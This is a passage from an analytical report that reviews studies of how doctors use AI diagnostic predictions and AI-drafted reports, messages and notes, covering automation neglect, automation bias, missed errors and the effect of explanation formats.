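Automation neglect alone can't explain the results. Someone who underweights useful evidence should still gain a little from it, but these radiologists did worse when the AI's predictions were uncertain, in the middle of the range. The best-fitting model included a second mistake: radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. In the example, the AI's prediction may be based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. It then adds almost nothing, so the right answer remains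 close to 20%, and a radiologist who moves to 34% has moved too far. A radiologist who generally underweights the AI can therefore still be misled by it on a particular case.

Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean the opposite of automation neglect, giving the AI more weight than one's own reading. As this report has used the term so far, a group of doctors can show automation bias on some cases while giving the machine too little weight on average. The radiologists also differed a good deal, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

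Other researchers have found similar neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports that participants kept giving weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) hints at the same thing in routine practice. It followed radiologists using software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They rejected the software's positive results more readily than its negative ones, yet follow-up imaging was less likely to support them when they dismissed a positive result than when they overrode a negative one and diagnosed a clot.

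Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists become involved in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction is rarely the best option, partly because they were about 4% slower with it. Many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if they correctly combined its prediction with their own reading.

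Co-author Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in an RSNA press release (2025).

The experiment is a limited guide to today's tools. It treated the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer, which favours whoever tends to agree with them. The AI was an academic model from 2019 that gave probabilities for a list of conditions. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion holds for generative AI, the kind that writes reports.

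### Language models and the doctors who use them

In the best-known example of doctors failing to benefit from a better machine, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

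This happened only partly because doctors ignored better advice. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own, so the answers the physicians saw may have been worse than the ones that scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians in prompting or building ready-made prompts into the software.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the second idea on the same cases with the same scoring. The trial gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, and comment on both. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other answered first and their initial answers were the baseline.

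| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' own first answers | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

This time the clinicians benefited. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, since the baseline scores and the AI's solo scores were both close to those in the earlier trial. The design probably explains much of the benefit, but they also report that first-time users of generative AI had fallen from 32% of participants to 8%. The second-opinion group also got a second attempt at each case, and no group revised its answers without AI, so some of that group's improvement might have come from looking again.

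The clinicians still did no better than the AI alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the second opinion raised the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Nearly all the decreases were one point out of four.

A less obvious problem with the second-opinion arrangement was that the AI seems to have anchored on the clinician's answer, despite instructions to disregard it. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the clinician's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. Asking the clinician to commit first protects the clinician from anchoring on the AI, but an AI that repeats the clinician's view can't correct much.

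Doctors still left good advice unused when it came from a much newer model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) drew 100 cases from real requests that general physicians had sent to specialists. In the current version of the study, 101 physicians wrote management plans for some of these cases, and they did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often omitted the AI's valuable recommendations, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had included those recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's. The doctors therefore had something to add, which counts against handing the cases over to the AI.

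### Helpful and harmful influence in one count

Most of these studies report averages, which don't show how often advice helped and how often it did harm. A Swedish study of ear infections counted both. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and gave them 30 seconds to classify each as normal, acutely infected or containing fluid without acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with diagnostic probabilities from an invented AI that was right on 18 and wrong on three.

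In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dermatology physicians answered questions with help from an LLM that cited sources. Their reported accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs where the advice was wrong, it fell from 41% to 25%.

| | Ear infections | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, advice right: switched to the right answer | 784 of 1,530 (51%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
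| Right at first, advice wrong: ended up wrong | 174 of 322 (54%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In both studies, the advice led doctors to change answers from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong. Doctors also failed to take good advice much more often than they were misled by bad advice (746 against 174 in the first study and 61 against 17 in the second). Judged by the number of errors alone, these doctors followed the machine too little.

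In the ear study, participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice at about the same rate as they gave up a wrong answer after right advice. They hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, and their accuracy rose because the advice was usually right. The dermatologists did distinguish, adopting right advice at nearly twice the rate they adopted wrong advice.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Swedish participants, because the three photographs with wrong advice were harder to begin with. For the 18 photographs with correct advice, the published counts imply a final accuracy of 78%, but the text reports 83%. The discrepancy probably comes from a row in which participants who were right at first, and whom the AI agreed with, changed to a wrong answer 284 times. Either people's answers varied a lot between viewings or somebody miscounted. The counts for the three photographs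 with wrong advice do match the reported accuracy.

In Hedman and colleagues' study, the most experienced physicians' accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group.

### When always deferring wins

In the ear study, always accepting the AI's answer would have given 86% accuracy, compared with the participants' 75%. In the dermatology study, the published counts imply that the LLM was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians using it were right in 82.6%. The invented example below shows which quantities determine whether deferring beats checking.

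In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a clinician is right in 75% and a model is right in 90%. Their errors are assumed to be independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong in the cases the model gets wrong. The clinician follows the model's advice selectively, with about the same success as the dermatologists, switching from a wrong answer to the model's right one 64% of the time and keeping a right answer against the model's wrong one equally often.

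| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after selective checking | Right if always deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 675 | 675 | 675 |
| Only the model | 225 | 144 | 225 |
| Only the clinician | 75 | 48 | 0 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 867 | 900 |

Checking is much better than working without the model, but deferring is better still. The clinician saves 48 patients from the model's errors and fails 81 others by sticking with a wrong answer. In general, checking wins only when

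$$s \times (\text{cases only the clinician gets right}) > (1 - r) \times (\text{cases only the model gets right})$$

where *s* is the share of right answers that the clinician keeps against wrong advice and *r* is the share of right suggestions that the clinician adopts. With the numbers above, the balance tips when the model's accuracy is about 84%. Below that, checking is better, and above it, deferring is.

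Assuming that clinicians and the AI make errors independently makes checking look more useful than it is when the same cases are hard for both, because clinicians can then catch fewer of the AI's errors. In the ear study, participants working unaided were right on only 41% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, compared with 67% of the rest.

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose five of the 75 cases that only the clinician gets right involve severe errors by the model, such as sending home a patient with a brain haemorrhage, and all the other errors are ordinary ones, such as an unnecessary scan. A clinician who catches 64% of the severe errors prevents about 3.2. Deferring therefore leads to about 36 fewer ordinary errors than checking, but 3.2 more severe ones. If a severe error does more than about 11 times as much harm as an ordinary one, checking is the better policy,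 although it produces more errors in total. Few people would consider a missed brain haemorrhage less harmful than 11 unnecessary scans.

The reversal depends on clinicians catching the model's severe errors and not making severe errors of their own. If they catch only 20% of the model's severe errors, a severe error has to be 36 times as bad before checking is better than deferring. If the clinician's mistake would be severe in at least nine of the 225 cases that only the model gets right, deferring is better however heavily severe harm is weighted, because clinicians who keep their own answers then make more severe errors than they prevent.

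### The errors that remain

Defenders of clinician review reply that however accurate a model is on average, nobody will catch its remaining errors if doctors always follow it. A model that is right in 90% of cases is still wrong for 100 patients in 1,000, and a doctor's signature on the wrong answer would not help them.

It is uncertain how much checking would help, because the rate at which doctors catch severe errors is largely unknown and there is reason to expect it to be low. Wu and colleagues found that following AI recommendations directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, so severe errors are not always rare. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. A doctor can't spot an omission by reading the advice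 critically, since everything in it may be correct. The doctor has to find what is missing without the AI's help, as with a cancer that mammography software has not marked.

It will be hard to tell from trials of good models whether clinicians catch rare, severe errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a randomised trial in which pathologists' accuracy got worse after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 readings, and improved more often than that. That is a good result for the average patient. But if a model made a severe error once in 1,000 cases, a trial of that size would contain about five such errors, too few to show whether pathologists catch most of them or hardly any.

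Hospitals can't easily tell from daily use whether radiologists have learned when to trust AI software or have stopped checking it. In the study of pulmonary embolism software, radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* notes that this fits either learning or automation bias, since both would reduce disagreement. If radiologists always deferred, disagreement would fall to zero, and hospitals could no longer use it to detect that the software had begun to fail.

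## Errors in machine-written reports, notes and messages

In most of the experiments described so far, doctors had to give their own answer, even if they only repeated the machine's, but a doctor editing a machine-written draft can finish the task by signing it unchanged.

Editing a draft also changes where the radiologist looks. A radiologist who dictates a report from scratch decides what to examine first, while one who edits a draft tends to work down the page, comparing each statement with the image. Few radiologists would dictate "no fracture" without having looked at the bones, but leaving the phrase in a draft takes no effort, whether or not anyone has looked.

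Omissions are a particular problem because, as with the cancers that mammography software left unmarked, there is nothing on the page to correct.

Drafts can also prevent errors. A draft may mention a small finding that a tired radiologist would have overlooked, or save typing time that the radiologist can spend on the image. To find out whether drafts do more harm than good, researchers need to know how many of a draft's errors remain in the signed document and how many errors the doctor would have made without the draft, but few studies measure both.

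### Printed readings of electrocardiograms

The oldest machine-written reports in wide use are the short readings that software prints on ECGs, which a physician then confirms or corrects. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) collected ECGs that software had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners. They reread the tracings and, where the software was wrong, checked the patient's records to see what happened next. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports a similar study in Swedish primary care that also covered atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder.

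| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose ECG the software read as showing the disorder | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients for whom the software was wrong | 382 | 89 |
| Wrong readings that the physician left uncorrected | 92 (24%) | 36 (40%) |
| Uncorrected errors as a share of all these patients | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Patients who received inappropriate treatment | 39 | 12 |

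The Swedish physicians left a larger share of the errors uncorrected, but a smaller share of their patients ended up with a false diagnosis, because the software made fewer errors.

On his ECG blog, the physician Smith cites a third study, his own 2019 paper, in which physicians reviewed software's readings for atrial fibrillation. When the software was wrong, the reading after review was correct 62% of the time. The three studies suggest that physicians leave roughly a quarter to two fifths of such errors in place. These physicians were doing their ordinary work, and they did better than the radiologists who were given wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

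Some of these physicians would have misread the tracings even without a computer's reading. *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals* accounts for this by comparing the same doctors' readings with and without suggestions. Thirty doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology, interpreted 100 ECGs, first alone and then with a single computer diagnosis that was deliberately wrong half the time. Wrong diagnoses lowered their accuracy and correct ones raised it, so at least part of the problem comes from the printed reading.

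A wrong computer reading can affect treatment even when the doctor reads the ECG correctly. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in training) interpreted the same ECG, some of them with a wrong computer reading printed on it. The wrong reading did not change their interpretation of the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The trial used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may be specific to that case. If the effect is real, counting the errors left in signed documents underestimates the harm, because some of the influence never appears in the text.

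Records of routine edits give some idea of which errors physicians catch. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 computer readings from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians signed. Physicians had changed 31% of the computer readings. They deleted terms related to ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) 7,290 times and added them 869 times.

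Physicians deleted more statements about ischaemia from the software's ECG reports than they added. They may have found it easier to strike out a wrong statement than to notice a missing one, or the software may have diagnosed ischaemia too readily. For abnormal rhythms, they made more additions (6,589) than deletions (4,971), so they evidently can add what is missing. The edit counts can't show which explanation is right because nobody reread the ECGs to see which edits were needed.

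The trend over time is also ambiguous. Physicians changed 42% of readings in 2011–12 and 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may explain the decline, and newer versions did replace older ones over the period. But the rate would also have fallen if physicians had stopped checking the readings.

### Replies to patients

Many US clinics let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use an LLM to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. According to a PcMED Project summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

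Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four AI-drafted messages that contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

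Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Only five noticed the omission in the reply about the sick child, where every sentence about stomach viruses could have been true. Most physicians also missed the wrong drug name, so errors in what a draft states can be hard to catch too.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the message and left the error in. They had evidently read the draft closely enough to want to change something. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would have counted these messages as properly checked.

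Biro and colleagues had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so the drafts may not have caused all of the errors. A physician writing from scratch would be very unlikely to make the same typo, but might give the same outdated vaccine advice or mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The sample was also small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between about 43% and 82%.

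In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have made the physicians less vigilant.

In real clinics, doctors have been much less willing to use drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three pilots with GPT-4 in working record systems, clinicians used about 12%, 18% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption and that nearly all drafts needed editing.

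A clinician who ignores four drafts in five is not deferring to the machine in general, but may still send a draft with an error in it if they choose drafts by length or tone. The live pilots mostly recorded how often clinicians used drafts, how long they took and whether they liked the tool, so it is unclear how many errors reached patients. In a simulation with cancer patients' messages that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unchanged.

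Careful editing may also use up the time that drafts are meant to save. In one of the pilots, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. A later analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors similarly found that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would need to write their own (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

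### Hospital summaries and visit notes

A hospital discharge summary includes a "hospital course," an account of what happened during the patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) compared hospital courses written by the patients' own clinicians with ones written by an LLM for 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Ten residents edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each version.

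The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Eight senior physicians, who also did not know which versions were AI-written, compared the edited pairs. They rated the AI versions more complete. They saw no difference in accuracy in 129 of the 200 comparisons, judged the physician-written version freer of false statements in 52, and judged the AI version freer of them in 19. The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favored the physician-written version.

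Automation bias would produce this pattern of fewer edits and more errors, and Small and colleagues mention it as one possible explanation, alongside the model, the prompt and the study design. However, nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them. If an AI draft started with five errors and a physician's draft with one, residents who removed three errors from the first and none from the second would have been more vigilant with the AI draft but still left more errors in it.

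Nobody told the residents which drafts were machine-written, though some may have guessed. If automation bias did play a part, their opinion of AI was therefore probably not the main reason. Editors in a hurry may instead see fewer reasons to stop and check a draft that is complete and well organised.

The study also shows why the amount of editing is a poor measure of safety. Small and colleagues measured editing as the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. The AI drafts were about 2,000 characters long. Changing "no fracture" to "fracture" removes three characters, including the space, or 0.15% of such a draft, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate paragraph might change 20%.

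The tool's errors are partly due to its age. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole hospital record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries and often got events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. NYU Langone has since planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and time, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's).

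The visit notes that AI scribes write raise the same problem on a larger scale. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites findings that 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content and that 3.45% of transcript sentences had relevant content that the note left out. If nobody corrected them, 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

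The two percentages are not directly comparable because a conversation has many more sentences than a note. For a consultation of 150 sentences and a note of 30, they imply about 0.4 inventions per note, of which about 0.2 would be serious, and about 5 omissions, of which about 0.9 would be serious. An omission is less likely to be serious than an invention, but in this example serious omissions are more than four times as common as serious inventions.

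Those errors were in drafts that a clinician had not yet reviewed. The best-known figure for errors after review comes from O'Kane and colleagues, who report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. Many speech recognition mistakes are garbled words that stand out on the page, while an LLM's mistakes are usually in good English and may be harder to notice. Speech recognition can also produce plausible errors. In an orthodontic test, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

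Studies of AI scribes often rely on clinicians to find the errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, rating how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Such ratings are useful for judging the software, but they can't show how many errors remain after review, because physicians can't rate errors they don't notice.

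### Draft radiology reports

The evidence on radiology drafts is more favourable. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one qualified radiologist and two residents report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and from a standard template for the other half. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors in half of them. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

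The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI draft. Errors did not increase, averaging 0.38 per report with the template and 0.27 with the draft.

The comparison with a template may partly explain why the drafts did so well. The template described a normal scan, with phrases such as "no pleural effusion" already filled in. It was therefore wrong about every abnormality, and a reader who overlooked one would sign a false statement that it was absent. A draft that correctly lists most of the abnormalities leaves fewer statements to fix, even if it contains one or two planted errors. Templates like this are standard in radiology, so the comparison is fair for a hospital, but it doesn't show how drafts compare with reports that radiologists write from scratch.

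The averages come from very few errors: about 8 in 30 reports with the AI draft and 11 in 29 with the template. Treating each error as an independent event gives a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates:

$$\frac{8/30}{11/29} \approx 0.70, \qquad \text{interval} \approx 0.70 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/8 + 1/11}} \approx 0.28 \text{ to } 1.75$$

The results are therefore compatible with anything from the drafts preventing nearly three quarters of errors to increasing them by three quarters. The true uncertainty is greater because the same three people wrote all the reports. A trial would need more than 1,000 reports in each group to reliably detect a 20% increase in errors.

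The number of planted errors that remained in the final reports also can't be worked out from the published averages. About 15 of the AI drafts should have contained planted errors, so the readers faced between 15 and 45 of them. Only about eight significant errors of any kind remained in the 30 reports. If the planted errors were all clinically significant, the readers must have removed at least about half of them, and perhaps nearly all. That would be considerably better than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, although the software helped by highlighting every abnormal finding in the draft, which draws attention to false findings but not to missing ones.

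Four of the study's seven authors, including Acosta and Rajpurkar, worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company Rajpurkar co-founded. They disclose this and describe the study as a pilot that needs to be followed by a larger trial with real AI drafts.

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI drafts in clinical use at a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, where radiologists could choose a template that contained a draft. It compares 11,980 X-rays reported this way with the same number that the radiologists reported before they began using the model. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no such change over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop.

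Other radiologists then reviewed 800 reports without knowing whether AI had drafted them, and rated those written with and without AI as equally accurate. The radiologists who were given AI drafts had edited them rather than simply signing them. For a typical chest X-ray, they added, removed or replaced a number of words equal to 31% of the words in the draft. For other X-rays, the figure was 63%.

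This is much stronger evidence than the pilot's that drafts can work in practice, but it is weaker evidence about rare errors. If one report in 100 contained a dangerous mistake, the peer review would have covered only about eight such reports. Radiologists also chose when to use the drafts, and may have avoided them for difficult images. The peer reviewers read finished reports, so if smooth writing makes an error harder for the signing radiologist to notice, it may do the same for the reviewer.

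Huang and colleagues also used the model's draft reports to look for unexpected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that needed treatment. The model flagged 72.7% of the X-rays that showed one and missed the rest. Measuring how often radiologists find a collapsed lung that the draft left out would be a better test of safety than averaging the ratings of 800 mostly ordinary reports.

Several other studies found that drafts helped. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with AI averaged 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for the others. Their scores also varied less, which suggests fewer very poor reports. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a trial of a South Korean model with five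 radiologists and 758 chest X-rays. Drafts saved 14 seconds per image and helped the radiologists detect more of certain abnormalities.

These results are compatible with those of Biro and colleagues, because most of the radiology studies measured the quality of all reports, whereas Biro and colleagues looked only at what happened when the draft was wrong.

### What a decisive study would measure

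Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-drafted reports, mostly in imaging. They judged none to be at low risk of bias. They could not combine the results on any outcome because no two studies measured the same thing comparably.

A decisive study would randomly assign clinicians to write up the same cases with an AI draft or without one. Independent experts would list every error in each draft beforehand, separate the omissions from the false statements and rate the harm each could do. They would then look for those same errors in the documents from both groups. The difference is the harm that a wrong draft does:

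$$h = P(\text{error in signed document} \mid \text{draft contains it}) - P(\text{same error} \mid \text{no draft})$$

The study would also need enough correct drafts to measure their benefit, *b*, which is the fall in the error rate when the draft is right. If *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong, drafting reduces errors overall only when

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h$$

Suppose a wrong draft raises the chance of an error by 40 percentage points and a correct one lowers it by 3. Drafting then reduces errors overall as long as fewer than about 7% of drafts are wrong. A hospital would therefore be right to adopt a model that is wrong 5% of the time, even though doctors signed many of its mistakes. The study would have to repeat the calculation for severe errors alone.

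Planting errors in machine-written drafts would make it practical to study how well clinicians catch severe errors, which are rare in real drafts. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that current models make, and most drafts should be correct so that clinicians don't become unusually suspicious. Clinicians would need to have their normal workload and be able to discard a draft, as they can in practice. Researchers would also have to vary the wording while keeping the content the same to find out whether polished prose itself makes errors harder to catch.

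Finally, the researchers would ask each clinician what they would do next for the patient, because the ECG trial suggests that a wrong reading can change the treatment without changing the signed text.

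## The effect of an output's form

Software can report pneumonia in a single word or in half a page that describes a shadow in the right lower lung, compares it with an earlier X-ray and recommends antibiotics. If the patient has no pneumonia, both outputs contain the same error. The claim that report-like output is especially risky means that more doctors would accept the error from the half page than from the single word.

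The half-page draft differs from the single word in several ways at once. Its prose is fluent and often confident. It is structured like a clinical document, with the findings before the conclusion. It includes reasons, and the software may add an image with the supposed evidence marked on it. It also usually reaches doctors before they have formed their own view. Some of these features might even help doctors catch an error, because they can check a stated reason against the image, which they can't do with a single word.

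To isolate the effect of form, researchers need to show clinicians the same wrong content in different forms. This is difficult because most features of form also add content. For example, an explanation that places the pneumonia in the right lower lung adds a claim about location, which may be true or false whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Most of the relevant experiments therefore changed both form and content to some extent.

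### Explanations in the language of radiology reports

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing report-like wording. They showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read such images but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a short written explanation for 20, with a heatmap (which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model) for 20, and with both an explanation and a heatmap for 20. The model had learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, so it picked up radiologists' ways of expressing certainty and doubt. Participants believed they were using four different AIs, but the same model made all the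 suggestions, 30% of which were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanation than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. The written explanation was most misleading when it was mostly true, when participants agreed with the wrong suggestion 10.1 points more often than they did without any explanation.

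An explanation of a wrong finding can be mostly true. It might correctly describe a hazy patch at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the image will find that it matches. The physicians who checked an LLM's cited sources faced a similar problem, since a source that supported the wrong answer made them more likely to accept it.

The written explanations also made participants more willing to accept correct suggestions, even when the explanation was poor. Across all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants still liked the text much more than the heatmaps. They thought the AI with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

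The study by Kayser and colleagues is fairly good evidence that a few sentences in a radiologist's style can make an error more convincing to doctors who are not radiologists. The style may not be the cause, because the sentences also described where to look and what participants would see there, and Kayser and colleagues did not test the same details in a plain list.

### Reasons, ranked lists and layouts

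Much longer explanations did not always make specialists easier to mislead. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

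| Format | Average length | GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed it when it was right | Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

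The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

The reasoning was three times as long as the single diagnosis, but radiologists followed wrong answers about equally often in both formats. Length and fluency alone therefore don't seem to have made errors more convincing. The ranked list was about as long as the reasoning, yet when its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it at least twice as often as they followed wrong answers in the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first one was wrong.

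A list of possible diagnoses is a standard part of clinical reasoning, so this result could mean that errors are more convincing in a familiar clinical format. But the three prompts led GPT-4 to make different errors. Its single diagnosis was wrong in five cases, the first diagnosis on its list in seven and its reasoned answer in four. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more plausible than the other errors. The researchers also counted radiologists as following the AI if they gave the same wrong diagnosis, including any who would have given it unaided.

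The researchers compared the formats on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Reasoning no longer had a significant advantage on these cases. However, every group with AI got about 90% or more of them right, so hardly any can have involved wrong advice, and the comparison holds content roughly constant only for correct advice.

The layout of an explanation may affect trust without affecting accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with an AI whose explanations appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers expected the practitioners to find highlighted text the least credible, but it received the highest trust ratings and was the most popular format. Accuracy did not differ significantly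 between the four formats, but the practitioners were right in about 96% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, which left little room for a difference. They also had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before the AI's answer appeared.

### Laypeople and physicians

The clearest evidence that written explanations increase a machine's influence comes from laypeople. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

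Each layperson looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. It gave its prediction and level of confidence either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale from an LLM.

| What accompanied the prediction | Change in laypeople's accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
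|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written rationale strengthened the influence of right and wrong predictions alike. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of wrong predictions, laypeople are better off on average with the rationale when

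$$4.8\,(1-q) > 6.5\,q, \quad \text{that is, when } q < 0.42$$

In the experiment, *q* was 0.17, so the rationale produced the largest overall improvement even though it made the AI's errors the most damaging. The calculation gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, although they are not equally serious.

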